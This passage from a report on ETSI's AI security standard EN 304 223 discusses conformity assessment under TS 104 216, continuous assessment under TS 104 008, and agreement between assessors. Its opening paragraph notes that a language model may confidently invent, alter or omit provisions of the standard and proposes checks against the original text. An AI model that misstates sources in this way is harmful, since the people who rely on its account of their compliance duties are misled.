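It would help to ask the model for the number and exact wording of each provision it relies on, then compare them with the original. This takes a few minutes and catches invented or altered text, but not provisions the model left out, so somebody still has to go through the full list at least once. A fair test would have staff identify their organisation's duties with and without a model, and would count confident mistakes separately from admitted doubts.

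### Checking conformity

The remedies above leave the bank unsure how to prove that it has followed the standard. ETSI left conformity verification out of its implementation guide and is preparing a separate document for it, TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)". According to EN 304 223, this specification provides guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions, but Wired-Gov described it as still in development in January 2026, the month after ETSI adopted the standard. An organisation that wants to use it should first check its status in ETSI's catalogue.

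A good assessment method would have to settle what the provisions leave open. It could specify how many files an assessor should trace to their source when checking the records of public training data. It would also have to define the attacker that a system must withstand and when testers may stop. These details would help practitioners understand what ETSI expects more than another set of examples would, even at companies that never hire an assessor.

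ETSI has already published a different specification, TS 104 008, which is easy to confuse with this one. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) describes it as a method for automated, continuous assessment of AI systems, covering quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. It is meant for systems that change too often for occasional audits, such as a fraud model that the bank retrains every month. Before software can check a requirement every day, somebody has to define it in measurable terms, which is easy when the check is for a missing hash but much harder when the requirement is "proportionate" protection.

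The comparison by Huang and colleagues shows that assessors can disagree even when they have detailed instructions. ETSI could run the same exercise on TS 104 216 by giving several assessors the same system and counting how often they agree on each provision. It could then rewrite the provisions on which they disagree.
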